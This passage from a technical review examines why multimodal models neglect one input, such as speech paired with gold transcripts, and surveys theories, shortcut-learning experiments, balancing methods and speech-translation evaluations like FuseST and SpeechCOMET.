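Noise is another possible obstacle, besides a small gradient. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta et al., 2025) argues that noise from one channel can block that channel's useful features in the layers that combine the channels. A single unit in these layers often responds to features from both channels. If a unit carries a useful text feature along with background noise from the recording, reducing its weight would suppress the noise but also lose the text feature, while increasing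 its weight would bring in more noise. The network then performs better if it keeps the text feature and ignores the speech.

Chaudhuri and colleagues give a lower bound on the share of units that mix channels. For encoders with outputs of equal size, the bound is one half for two channels, two thirds for three and three quarters for four. They describe the bound as growing quadratically with the number of channels, but that holds only if the total size of the outputs stays fixed. They attribute the mixing to a known tendency of gradient training to change weights along only a few independent directions, which leaves too few to represent the noise separately.

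Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the account on MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. The neglected channel's encoder predicted outcomes less well when it learned only through the fused network than when it also had its own training objective. Small gradients would also explain this result. A second result was more specific to the account. When the researchers forced the neglected channel to have more influence, the fused representation used sharply fewer independent directions, which fits the idea that noise and useful features were sharing them.

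To fix this, they trained the neglected encoder to match the output of the encoder the network did use, a method called distillation. This prevented the loss of directions and slightly improved the prediction of patient deaths. The area under the curve, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, rose from 0.920 to 0.935. For speech, the method could help an encoder represent words more cleanly. It seems less suited to tone, because a text encoder's output contains no information about tone.

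Two of the main theorems assume that each feature carries the same amount of unique information about the answer. A clean transcript paired with a noisy recording clearly violates this assumption.

### The cost of a rule

In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, a learner weighs the length of a rule's description against the errors the rule leaves. The account compares finished rules and does not cover the steps of training. A rule that is quick to learn counts as having a short description. To estimate description length, they trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up the extra loss from before the networks mastered the rule.

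Experiments tested the account on coloured digits with small patterns, or watermarks, along the edge. Colour was easy to learn and predicted the label fairly well, while shape was harder to learn but more reliable. In a second set of tests, the watermarks were the best predictor of all, but a network had to memorise many of them. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in the first set of tests and from shape to watermarks in the second. The training-set sizes at which they switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but real networks changed gradually and mixed the rules during the transition.

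### Starting from a pretrained language model

Most of these results concern networks that start from random weights. In an audio-language model, usually only the adapter starts this way, because the language model and the speech encoder have already been trained extensively. It is therefore unclear how much of the theory applies to these models.

The factor behind gradient starvation applies to language models too, since it depends on the loss and not on the kind of network. When a language model chooses among thousands of words, the gradient on the right word's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives that word. If the model can predict the word with 99% confidence from a transcript in the prompt, the signal is weak from the first step. But developers often train the adapter on recordings without transcripts in the prompt, so speech gets the full signal. A model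 could learn to recognise words from sound in that stage and still get almost no signal to check a transcript against the recording later.

In the linear theory, a pretrained model starts in the middle of the unimodal phase. The ratio t_S / t_T has no meaning here, because the model learned text long before joint training began. But r_S may still matter, since it sets how fast speech can grow once text is in place. In the half-scale example, r_S is about fifty times as large with noisy text as with clean text. I would not apply that factor to a real model, because its trained upper layers could pass a strong signal to the adapter and shorten the delay.

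Neither the language model nor the encoder starts from random weights, so the random race in modality competition largely disappears. Huang and colleagues do not analyze pretrained encoders, but they suggest that pretraining helps because it gives each channel good features in advance. The second phase still applies, in which a channel that is already ahead stays ahead.

The fusion-layer account could apply to a language model, whose units also respond to many features at once. But the experiments on hospital records didn't involve a language model, and the assumption of equal information doesn't hold here. The compression account fits pretrained models most easily, because it measures how hard a rule is to encode given what the learner already knows. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complicated rules easier to encode, so that a network adopts them with less data, though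 their own tests used networks trained from scratch. An encoder trained on transcription would presumably make rules about spoken words easier to encode than rules about tone.

Measurements on pretrained models don't yet support one theory over the others. *Tri-PvP* (2026) trained linear probes on two models that accept images, audio and text, to detect which channel a model favours when the channels conflict. The preference was generally detectable from early layers, although a preference for audio was the hardest to detect. In Gemma4 the preference became clearer towards the middle and late layers, while in Qwen2.5 it was almost fully detectable within the first few. None of the theories predicts this difference between the models, and a probe cannot show how the preference arose in training.

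### Where the accounts disagree

Some of the accounts make different predictions about what would happen if a developer changed the training of a system that neglects speech:

| Account | Longer training | New random start | More data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Unimodal phase | Network learns speech, unless text already fits every example | Little change | Permanent neglect becomes less likely |
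| Modality competition | Little change | Can change which channel wins | Little change |
| Compression | No prediction | Little change | Network learns speech once the savings exceed the cost |

Only the fusion-layer account attributes the neglect to noise in the speech. It predicts that cleaner recordings or a distilled encoder would help even if the transcripts stayed the same. The accounts also differ on where to join the channels. The linear theory implies that joining them early is better, while Chaudhuri and colleagues present collapse as a problem for any method of fusion.

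Adding a few bad transcripts to the training data would help distinguish gradient starvation from the compression account. If the text gives a margin of −5, the gradient factor is 0.993, so one such example has as much weight in the gradient as about 150 examples that the text gets right with a margin of 5. Gradient starvation therefore predicts that even a few bad transcripts will start to strengthen the speech weights. The compression account instead predicts a threshold. If the rule for using speech takes 10,000 bits to describe, the invented figure from the earlier example, and speech saves about 7 bits on each bad transcript, the rule shortens the total description only after roughly 1,400 of them.

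## Training experiments with images, video and synthetic data

Theories of why a model ignores an input are easiest to test when researchers can control how useful each input is and how hard its information is to extract. Most such experiments have used images, video or synthetic data instead of speech and transcripts. Those from before 2025 mostly showed that the neglect occurs, and much of the later work tries to correct it.

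### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often mixed the two together.

Each artificial example has one of two labels and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matches it at most that often. The researchers multiplied each number by a chosen factor and mixed the two into a list of 100 numbers. The network received only this list. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing how often its sign matches the label. The researchers could also make a feature harder to recover by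 passing it through the layers of a random network.

Since both features carry information, some use of the shortcut is correct. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier:

reliance = agreement with the shortcut − agreement with the core feature

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

They measured agreement on 900 test points that cover all combinations of the two features. Agreement with a feature is 1 if the answers follow that feature alone and 0 if they are unrelated to it. For a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, their settings imply that the best classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0, which is 0.67 higher than the best classifier's, so its bias would be 0.67.

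When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even though it was right less often. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. If the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was more predictive.

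Linear models showed little bias, which seems to conflict with the experiment by Puli and colleagues, where a linear model relied too heavily on the larger of two numbers. The difference probably comes from the data. In Puli and colleagues' data, one number was always right, so many sets of weights classified every training example correctly, and the training process determined which set the model learned. In Hermann and colleagues' data, no set of weights classified every example correctly, so the loss had a single lowest point, which a linear model could reach.

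In an earlier experiment, reported in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple shapes whose colour, form, size and orientation each identified the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on new combinations in which these cues pointed to different classes. All three types of network almost always relied on colour. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead. The ranking of cues barely changed over ten random starts, so chance had little effect on which cue the networks used. This counts somewhat against the role of chance in the theory of modality competition, although these cues all came from one channel.

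### How to separate the two properties for speech and text

A gold transcript predicts the correct output better than a recording does, and it is also easier for a model to use. A model trained on both may rely on the text for either reason, and we can't tell which from ordinary training data.

An experiment could separate them with spoken orders for "fifteen" or "fifty". A synthetic voice reads the number clearly but reads the wrong one in a fixed share of examples, and the transcripts contain the wrong number in another fixed share, independently of the voice. This sets the predictivity of each channel exactly. To make the text less available, the experimenter replaces every letter according to a fixed code, which preserves all the information. After training, a conflict test shows which channel the model follows:

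| Right in training | Form of the text | Model follows, if predictivity decides | Model follows, if availability decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 95%, speech 90% | Ordinary | Text | Text |
| Text 95%, speech 90% | In code | Text | Speech |
| Text 90%, speech 95% | Ordinary | Speech | Text |
| Text 90%, speech 95% | In code | Speech | Speech |

The first row resembles normal training, and both explanations predict the same result there. In the third row, speech and text disagree in 14% of the training examples, and speech is right in 68% of those. A model that still followed the text would be only 90% accurate when 95% was possible.

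The experimenter would first have to check that the code makes text harder to use than speech, for example by training a model on each channel alone and comparing how many examples it needs. The code would be a drastic change for a pretrained language model, because pretraining on ordinary text is a large part of why it can use text so easily.

### The greedy learner hypothesis

With two whole channels, researchers usually can't set availability directly, so they measure how much a trained network depends on each. The gesture-recognition network of Wu and colleagues has one branch for colour video and one for depth images. Each branch makes its own prediction, and fusion layers pass summaries between them. To cut a branch off, the researchers replace the summary from the other branch with its average over the training set. The conditional utilisation rate is the share of accuracy that the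 branch then loses:

u(depth | colour) = (A − A′) / A

Here A is the accuracy of the colour branch with the depth summaries, and A′ is its accuracy without them. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy and the depth branch lost 1%, so the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth.

The greedy learner hypothesis is that a network trained on several channels comes to rely on the one it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. Each branch of this network had its own loss, so learning from colour would have directly lowered the colour branch's loss. Apparently the branch could lower that loss faster by using depth information from the fusion layers. A separate loss for speech might fail in the same way if the speech branch has access to the text.

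Calculating the utilisation rate requires a finished model and a test set, so Wu and colleagues use a substitute during training called conditional learning speed. It compares the size of the updates to the fusion layers that feed a branch with the size of the updates to the branch itself, each relative to the size of the weights. In their balancing method, they use this measure to determine which channel needs more training.

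A low rate doesn't by itself show that training went wrong, because the channel may have had nothing to add.

### Encoders weakened by joint training

A more direct test is to train the same encoder once alone and once together with another channel, and compare the two. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) did this with two video collections in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*. After training, they froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on its output. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent. The joint results come from a network that combined the channels in a single linear layer.

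| Collection and channel | Encoder trained alone | Encoder trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, video frames | 23.17 | 15.56 |
| VGG-Sound, sound | 45.15 | 43.44 |
| UCF101, video frames | 77.08 | 75.66 |
| UCF101, movement between frames | 74.99 | 48.08 |

Joint training weakened every encoder, but some much more than others. On UCF101, the movement encoder did almost as well as the video-frame encoder when each was trained alone, so a lack of information can't explain why it did so badly in the joint network. Du and colleagues call this "modality laziness", and their explanation is much like gradient starvation.

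They propose two remedies. One trains a separate model for each channel and combines the predictions. The other trains the channels jointly while pushing each encoder's output to match that of an encoder trained alone. To choose between them, a developer can train a linear classifier on the separately trained encoders and compare it with a plain average of the separate predictions. If the classifier does better, combining the channels' features helps and joint training is worth keeping. On some VGG-Sound classes, the joint network's accuracy exceeded the sum of the two single-channel models' accuracies. Separate training would lose this benefit, and in speech it would probably miss sarcasm that depends on words and tone together.

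Later experiments found the same weakening and looked at when it happens. Long, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection*, trained networks to find faults in manufactured objects from colour and depth images. The two channels learned at similar rates when trained alone, but in joint training one improved faster early on. The researchers then blurred some of the images at the start of training and restored them afterwards. One network's score for detecting faulty objects fell from 95.4 to 88.2 when they blurred only the colour images, and to 78.4 when they blurred both channels. A further 200 rounds of training on sharp images raised the 78.4 only to 79.3. Blurring both channels later in training lowered the score by little more than a point.

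This suggests that a channel that is poor early in training may never catch up, contrary to the simplest version of the linear theory. But Long and colleagues tried the longer training only after blurring both channels, so the result doesn't show directly that a model will keep neglecting a single channel.

If a developer freezes the pretrained speech encoder of an audio-language model, joint training can't weaken it. But the adapter and the language model could still fail to use the encoder's output.

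### Translation with an accompanying picture

The closest precedent for combining speech with a transcript is translating a caption together with the picture it describes. The caption corresponds to the transcript, and the picture to the recording. By 2018, researchers had found that these systems translated about as well with the wrong picture as with the right one. Many attributed this to the picture features or to the way the models combined them with the text.

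Multi30K, the standard collection, has short, repetitive captions that a system can translate without the picture. In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) suspected that this was why systems made little use of the pictures. They replaced some words with a blank marker in both the training and test data, then retrained the systems. The scores below are for translation into French on METEOR, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale of 0 to 100.

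With complete captions, the best systems with pictures scored 70.9 and the text-only system scored 70.6, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers blanked out the main nouns, about a quarter of all words, adding pictures raised the score by up to 4.2 points. When they blanked out only the colour words, 3% of the total, pictures still produced a small but reliable gain.

They also tested one type of model with the wrong pictures, and trained a "blinded" version on wrong pictures from the start:

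| Change in METEOR, compared with correct pictures | First four words of each caption | Complete caption |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pictures at test time only | −6.4 | −0.7 |
| Wrong pictures in training and at test time | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| No pictures at all | −3.7 | −0.3 |

The blinded models did about as well as text-only ones, so they had learned to ignore pictures that didn't help. The models trained on shortened captions did worse with wrong pictures than if they had never had pictures, so the pictures strongly affected their translations. The architecture was the same throughout, so the difference came from the text in the training data.

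#### Are small gains evidence of use?

Several systems still scored slightly higher with pictures on complete captions. *Good for Misconceived Reasons* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the pictures caused such gains. Its models multiply each number in the picture vector by a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1, before adding the picture to the text. After training on complete captions, the average gate was below 0.0000000001 in nearly every test. The models nevertheless beat the text-only system by up to about one point on BLEU, another 100-point scale.

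Replacing the picture features with random noise gave similar gains. In 18 direct comparisons, the models with real features did better in ten and those with noise did better in eight. The researchers concluded that the extra input had acted as regularisation, which makes a network less likely to memorise its training data. A fused system that slightly outperforms its text-only counterpart may likewise not be using the words in the recording, so replacing the speech with random noise is a sensible control.

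When Wu, Kong and colleagues blanked out about 45% of the words in the captions, their best model scored 16.67 with pictures, 12.08 with noise and 11.39 with text alone. Yet its average gate was only 0.011 with pictures, barely above the 0.010 with noise. A gate of practically zero means the picture has no effect, but the size of a larger gate is a poor measure of how much the picture helps.

The gate started near 0.5 and fell during training. The researchers infer that the network relied on pictures until its text encoder improved. They may be right, but an untrained gate of this type starts near 0.5 whatever the input, so the early value is weak evidence.

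#### What followed

Later work changed the data so that the picture would matter. *Vision Matters When It Should* (2021) describes one method, in which researchers back-translated captions from a gender-neutral language so that the text no longer revealed a person's gender. The paper reports that two types of model then relied more on the pictures. *VIDA* (2026) is a collection of ambiguous sentences that need a picture to clarify them, made because good scores on ordinary tests don't show how much the picture contributes.

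Current models use pictures selectively without being trained on blanked-out words. In *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a model that accepts text and images, translate 344 English sentences into Chinese. For sentences that were ambiguous without the picture, such as "He is holding a bat", the picture raised the average score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, from 82.79 to 86.85. For sentences that were clear from the text alone, it added 0.3 points or less. A developer who tested only on the clear sentences might conclude that the model ignored pictures.

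These results support the view that a model uses a second channel when the text leaves something open. They are weaker evidence about text that is wrong. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023) points out that a blank marker signals that something is missing, which most errors in real text do not. A picture can show which meaning of "bat" is intended, but "fifty" in a transcript looks complete even when it is wrong.

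In one example from Caglayan and colleagues, a caption misspelled "son". The model trained on complete captions translated the misspelled word, while the model trained on captions with blanks correctly produced the French for "child". But the second model had received a blank in place of the misspelling, so it had no wrong word to override.

### Balancing methods

Balancing methods change the training process rather than the data. Many scale each encoder's gradients. OGM-GE, published in 2022, estimates how much each channel contributes to the score of the right answer, reduces the gradient of the channel that contributes more, and adds random noise. The smaller gradient slows the dominant channel's learning, which gives the weaker channel more time to learn before the loss becomes small.

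The alternative is to boost the weaker channel. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, argue that earlier attempts failed because they judged each channel by the joint loss, which mostly reflects the dominant channel. They attach a probe to each encoder and block its gradient so that it can't affect the encoder. The probe's accuracy P then sets the boost:

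weakness = (best P − own P) / (best P − worst P + ε)

boost = 1 + α × weakness, up to a maximum of 2

ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Because the formula divides by the gap between the channels, the weaker of two channels gets almost the full boost whether it is 2 points behind or 20. With α at 0.75, the formula multiplies that channel's gradient by about 1.75 in both cases.

Vo and colleagues ran the methods under matched conditions. These are some of their accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs:

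| Data | Plain joint training | OGM-GE | Boost alone | OGM-GE and boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (acted emotions; sound and video) | 61.59 | 69.14 | 62.72 | 71.45 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions; sound and video) | 79.05 | 77.25 | 79.17 | 77.33 |
| CMU-MOSI (sentiment; text, sound and video) | 72.42 | 72.68 | 71.89 | 72.60 |
| CH-SIMS (sentiment; text, sound and video) | 70.42 | 72.47 | 69.80 | 72.43 |

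On CREMA-D, most of the gain came from slowing the dominant channel. The boost added another 2.31 points, or 1.60 in a larger comparison with fifteen runs of each version. On the sentiment data, where text alone is nearly sufficient, the boost added nothing. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an undertrained channel from one with little to contribute, and that it would amplify a channel of pure noise.

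Slowing a whole encoder can also do harm. In the Kinetics-Sounds tests reported in *AIM* (Shen, Chen and Zhang, 2025), OGM-GE raised a network's video accuracy from 30.42% to 34.55% but lowered its sound accuracy from 58.61% to 55.83%. AIM instead identifies the slowest-learning weights in each part of both encoders and trains those harder. This improved both video and sound accuracy, and raised the whole network's accuracy from 65.04% to 72.40%. The whole network's accuracy also rose from 67.47% to 81.32% on CREMA-D and, with a transformer network, from 76.96% to 79.51% on CMU-MOSI.

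These figures depend heavily on the set-up. On Kinetics-Sounds, Vo and colleagues' untreated network scored higher than Shen and colleagues' balanced one. On CREMA-D, Vo and colleagues describe sound as the dominant channel, while Shen and colleagues found video stronger.

For a system trained on gold transcripts, at most doubling the signal for learning speech would probably achieve little, because gradient starvation can weaken that signal by a factor of thousands. Slowing the text encoder from the start seems more promising, but not if the model has already learned the text well, as a pretrained language model has.

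### The dispute over sentiment analysis

In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) tested several balancing methods on CMU-MOSI and a larger collection, CMU-MOSEI, and found that none reliably beat plain joint training. With text and video on CMU-MOSI, plain training scored 74.35%, and the balancing methods ranged from 73.50% to 75.51%. Training each encoder alone before training them together scored highest, at 75.72%. With sound and video on CMU-MOSI, every balancing method did worse than plain training. They didn't test text with sound, the pair closest to a fused speech system, because they expected text to dominate there too.

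Their explanation is that the methods use how fast a channel fits the training data as a measure of how much it contributes. They tested the difference on artificial data. In one condition, the channel the network learned faster was also reliable on new data, and OGM-GE lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% by suppressing it. In the other, the faster-learned channel was perfect in training but misleading on new data, much like training on gold transcripts and testing on very bad ASR transcripts. OGM-GE was right to suppress the channel in this case, but test accuracy stayed at 10.1% because the network still learned the shortcut, only more slowly.

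In another artificial task, each example had its label in one of two channels, and a network could tell which one only by comparing them. Plain joint training reached 88%, and adding the gradient-slowing part of OGM-GE reduced this to 76%. Neither channel was useful alone, so there was no dominant channel to slow. A similar drop is conceivable in speech when the meaning depends on a mismatch between words and tone.

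The choice of optimiser may explain part of the disappointing result on real data. Kaffeza and colleagues ran their main comparison with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its usual size. A constant factor on the gradient therefore cancels out, and Vo and colleagues found that Adam cancels most of the scaling. This put methods that only scale gradients at a disadvantage. It doesn't explain why the two tested methods that change the loss or the order of the updates also gave no reliable gains. The comparison did not include AIM, which did improve the CMU-MOSI score.

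The results conflict less than they seem to, because the largest gains come from sound and video, while the weakest results come from data where the text is nearly enough on its own. Fused speech systems trained on gold transcripts are closer to the second case.

Kaffeza and colleagues also estimated how accurate a system could be if it weighted its channels differently for each example. With the best single set of weights, a three-channel model was right on 79.88% of CMU-MOSI examples. Choosing the best weights for each example raised this to 88.57%. That figure is too optimistic as a target because choosing the weights required knowing the correct answers, and some of the gain comes from having several guesses per example.

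They recommend setting the weights by accuracy on data held out from training. For a fused speech system, the held-out examples would need ASR transcripts of the quality expected in use. With gold transcripts, the text would again get nearly all the weight.

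## Replacing one input at a time in speech translation systems

In speech translation, the right output depends mostly on the words, which both the recording and the transcript contain. Yin and colleagues observed that their translation model, FuseST, relied on the gold transcript and neglected the speech when it received both. They call this a shortcut and explain that a gold transcript is easier to use than speech and is enough for a good translation.

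But they give no figures for it. The paper has no appendix, and all of its scores for speech and text together use ASR transcripts as the text. Yin and colleagues had already described the neglect in a May 2023 preprint, also without testing for it. Their experiments instead show how well a model combines speech and text when its training includes imperfect text.

### How FuseST works

FuseST's speech encoder is a pretrained network, wav2vec 2.0, followed by two layers that cut the length of its output to a quarter. The model then joins speech and text into one sequence:

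speech tag, speech vectors, text tag, gold-or-ASR tag, text vectors

Each tag is a special token with its own vector. The last tag marks the transcript as gold or ASR. Six encoder layers process the sequence, and six decoder layers produce the translation. The same layers can also translate from speech alone or text alone, so Yin and colleagues can compare all three inputs in one trained model.

For English to German, the network first learned from 4.5 million pairs of written sentences and then from 408 hours of TED talks. Yin and colleagues transcribed the talks with a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper, at a word error rate of about 22%, and trained on both these transcripts and the gold ones. The tag is meant to make the model use the speech more when the text comes from a recogniser. It has the same role as the label for clean and noisy text in the earlier worked example.

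But the tag shows only where a transcript came from. A recogniser with an average error rate of 22% still gets some sentences completely right, and those transcripts get the same tag as the ones with errors.

### Scores with speech, text and both

The scores are in BLEU, which compares machine translations with human ones:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine translations that also occur in the human ones, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of two, three and four words. The factor b is below 1 if the machine translations are too short. These are FuseST's scores on TED talks:

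| Translation from English into | ASR text | Speech | Speech and ASR text | Gold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28.6 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Spanish | 33.5 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 37.7 |
| French | 37.7 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 44.1 |

Adding speech to the ASR text raised the German score by 0.6 points, while replacing the ASR text with gold text raised it by 5.6. Across the three languages, adding speech recovered between a tenth and a fifth of the points lost to recognition errors.

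Gains this small might not come from the speech. In the caption experiments of Wu, Kong and colleagues, random noise helped about as much as pictures did. Yin and colleagues didn't try random noise, but another of their results makes this explanation unlikely. A model that ignored the speech would not improve with a better speech encoder, but when they used stronger encoders, the German score for both channels rose from 29.2 to 30.3. The score for speech alone rose from 27.7 to 30.0, while the score for ASR text alone stayed almost the same.

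Speech helped more in translation into Chinese. On three test sets, speech alone scored 1.6 to 1.8 points higher than ASR text, and the two together scored 2.1 to 2.3 points higher than the text. Yin and colleagues also tried combining the channels with a method adapted from translation with pictures. That version scored 0.3 to 0.8 points lower with both channels than with speech alone. Relying too much on poor text would lower the score in this way, but so could other faults in the fusion.

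Part of FuseST's training may discourage the model from using speech. Some of its loss terms pull the translations from speech, from text and from both towards each other, and if the three became identical, adding speech would never change a translation. In German, adding speech to ASR text gained 0.9 points when the model was trained without the five auxiliary loss terms and 0.6 when it was trained with them. The full model still scored higher, because the auxiliary terms improved translation from text by 1.0 point and from both inputs by 0.7.

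A better recogniser would leave fewer errors for the speech to correct. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that cascades are still the most reliable translation systems overall, although speech language models cope better with noise.

### When the speech helped

On one of the Chinese test sets, Yin and colleagues sorted the sentences by the word error rate of their transcripts. Adding speech slightly lowered the BLEU score when the error rate was below 5%. Above 5%, it raised the score, and the gain grew as the transcripts got worse. This is better evidence than the average scores that speech can serve as a backup, because it shows that speech helps where the text fails.

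Yin and colleagues think the loss below 5% occurs because a good transcript is enough and the speech adds noise. The tag might also contribute, since it encourages the model to use speech even when a particular ASR transcript has no errors.

The preprint suggests how a translation model might detect an error without a tag. When a recogniser transcribes "I'm watching Douyin" as "I'm watch doing", the sentence makes so little sense that the model gives every translation a low probability, which could lead it to use the speech. This wouldn't help with the caller's order, because "fifty boxes" is an ordinary phrase.

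#### A training task that didn't help

Yin and colleagues also tried to teach the model directly which stretch of speech belongs to which words. They used a forced aligner, a program that matches each word of a transcript to its place in the recording. In an extra training task, they blanked out one to four consecutive words, kept only the speech for those words, and had the model predict them.

The model's scores with both speech and text fell by 1.1 to 2.2 points on the three Chinese test sets, to slightly below its scores with speech alone. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to alignment errors. Another possible reason is that filling in blanks does not train the model to discount text that looks complete.

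None of these experiments isolates the effect of the gold-or-ASR tag. One could test it by giving FuseST the same ASR transcript under each tag and swapping the audio. If the tag works as intended, the swap should reduce translation quality more under the ASR tag. *Whisper-UT* (2025) describes a later model with a similar token for imperfect transcripts. On one collection, that model scored 0.4 and 0.6 BLEU points higher with a marked ASR transcript than without one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the token's effect either.

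### SpeechCOMET

*Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model uses each channel in a related task, judging translations. Its SpeechCOMET models are trained to predict the score a person would give a machine translation. They receive the translation and its source, which can be speech, a transcript or both, but no human translation for comparison.

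When SpeechCOMET receives both, a text encoder turns the transcript into a single vector s_t and the translation into a vector h. A speech encoder called SONAR turns the whole recording into one vector, and a learned layer converts this to the same size, giving s_a. The model adds the two source vectors:

s = s_t + s_a

A small network then computes the score from h, s, and their element-wise absolute differences and products. Züfle and colleagues also tried averaging the source vectors or joining them through a learned layer, but adding them worked best.

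The small network receives only the sum, so it can't easily compare the recording with the transcript. If one contains "fifteen" and the other "fifty", the network could detect the mismatch only if the learned layer kept speech and text information separate within the sum.

#### The rank correlation

The test data are recorded conference talks that four systems translated into German and Chinese. They come from IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition at a conference on spoken language translation. The measure is Kendall's tau-b, which compares how the model and human judges rank different translations of the same segment:

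τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + M))

C is the number of pairs that the model and the judges put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. H is the number of pairs that only the judges scored as equal, and M is the number that only the model scored as equal. Four translations make six pairs. If C is 5 and D is 1, τ_b is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Züfle and colleagues average this over segments and multiply it by 100. A score of 0 means no relation to the human ranking. If there were no ties, a score of 25.8 would mean agreement with the human ranking on 63% of pairs.

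#### Swapping speech and text separately

The swap tests replaced the recording, the transcript, or both, while keeping the translation the same. The larger of the two models has a stronger text encoder.

| Model | Correct inputs | Change with wrong audio | Change with wrong text | Change with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller SpeechCOMET | 25.8 | −1.4 | −17.2 | −17.8 |
| Larger SpeechCOMET | 34.4 | −0.3 | −30.6 | −30.2 |

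Both models depended almost entirely on the text. Even the loss of 1.4 points may overstate the use of speech. Züfle and colleagues examined 50 examples where the wrong audio hurt performance and found that some of the original recordings had been cut in the wrong place. In one, the audio contained only "Right." while the translation covered a whole sentence.

SpeechCOMET models made little use of the speech even when they received no transcript. The speech-only model scored 20.1 with SONAR as its encoder and 17.8 with Whisper's encoder. Using the wrong audio lowered these scores by 3.1 and 2.4 points respectively, but neither loss was statistically significant. The models apparently judged most translations from the translated text alone, for example by how fluent it was.

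Speech is clearly usable for this task. *HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026), which receives only the recording and the translation, scored 29.1 on the competition's test set, against 28.5 for CometKiwi, a text-only model that had gold transcripts. HydraQE processes the recording piece by piece together with the translation, whereas SpeechCOMET reduces the recording to one vector before combining it with anything. HydraQE also learned from the scores of two large text-based models, so the design may not fully explain the difference. Its narrow lead over CometKiwi doesn't establish that speech adds information to a gold transcript, because the two models differ in much more than their input.

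#### Worse transcripts

If speech worked as a backup, the performance of a model with both speech and text should drop less than that of a text-only model when the transcripts get worse. Züfle and colleagues replaced the human transcripts with ones from a large version of Whisper, which had a word error rate of 24.4% on these talks.

| Model | Input | Human transcripts | ASR transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
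| COMETKiwi | Text | 34.6 | 28.6 |
| Larger SpeechCOMET | Speech and text | 34.4 | 28.4 |
| Small model trained on text translations | Text | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| Small model trained on speech translations | Text | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| Smaller SpeechCOMET | Speech and text | 25.8 | 22.0 |

The larger SpeechCOMET and COMETKiwi have the same text encoder, and both lost 6.0 points. The smaller SpeechCOMET lost more than either small text-only model and ended up with about the same score. So speech didn't compensate for recognition errors at either size.

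On IWSLT's second measure, which ranks the four translation systems instead of individual translations, the larger model's score rose by 6.5 points with ASR transcripts. This measure is unstable because it ranks only four systems, and Krahn and Fosler-Lussier saw it vary widely during training on the same data.

The smaller SpeechCOMET's lead with human transcripts may not come from speech either. It was trained first on text translations and then on speech translations, while each text-only model had only one of these stages. A version without the first stage scored 22.8, and so did the text-only model trained on the same speech translations. Züfle and colleagues don't report a text-only model with both stages, which would have been the right comparison.

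It is also unclear how clean the training transcripts were. Züfle and colleagues describe the transcripts in their test data as human-made, but IWSLT describes the transcripts accompanying its recordings as ASR output. The results are therefore good evidence of neglect, but weaker evidence that gold transcripts caused it.

### Gender and prosody

A transcript may be enough to judge most translations, so an average over ordinary talks might not show whether the models occasionally use the voice. Züfle and colleagues therefore also tested the models on pairs of translations where the voice determines which one is right.

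One set has 1,612 pairs in Spanish, French and Italian, where the form of a word can depend on the speaker's gender. The other has 15,972 pairs in German, Spanish and Japanese that differ according to the speaker's prosody (stress, intonation, pauses and emotional tone). A model is right on a pair if it scores the better translation higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

On prosody, both SpeechCOMET models scored between 49.9% and 50.0% in every language. On gender, they scored between 51.1% and 58.0%, but COMETKiwi, which received no audio, scored between 55.2% and 61.5%. A score somewhat above 50% on the gender set therefore doesn't show that a model used the voice.

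Probes show that the reason differs between encoders. For speaker gender, emotion, and questions versus statements, probes on the SONAR version did little better than always guessing the most common answer. SONAR's training gives sentences with the same meaning similar representations, and Züfle and colleagues suggest that this removes differences in how people say them. Probes on the Whisper version recovered all three features well, yet its scores on the gender and prosody tests were no better, so it had the information but did not use it.

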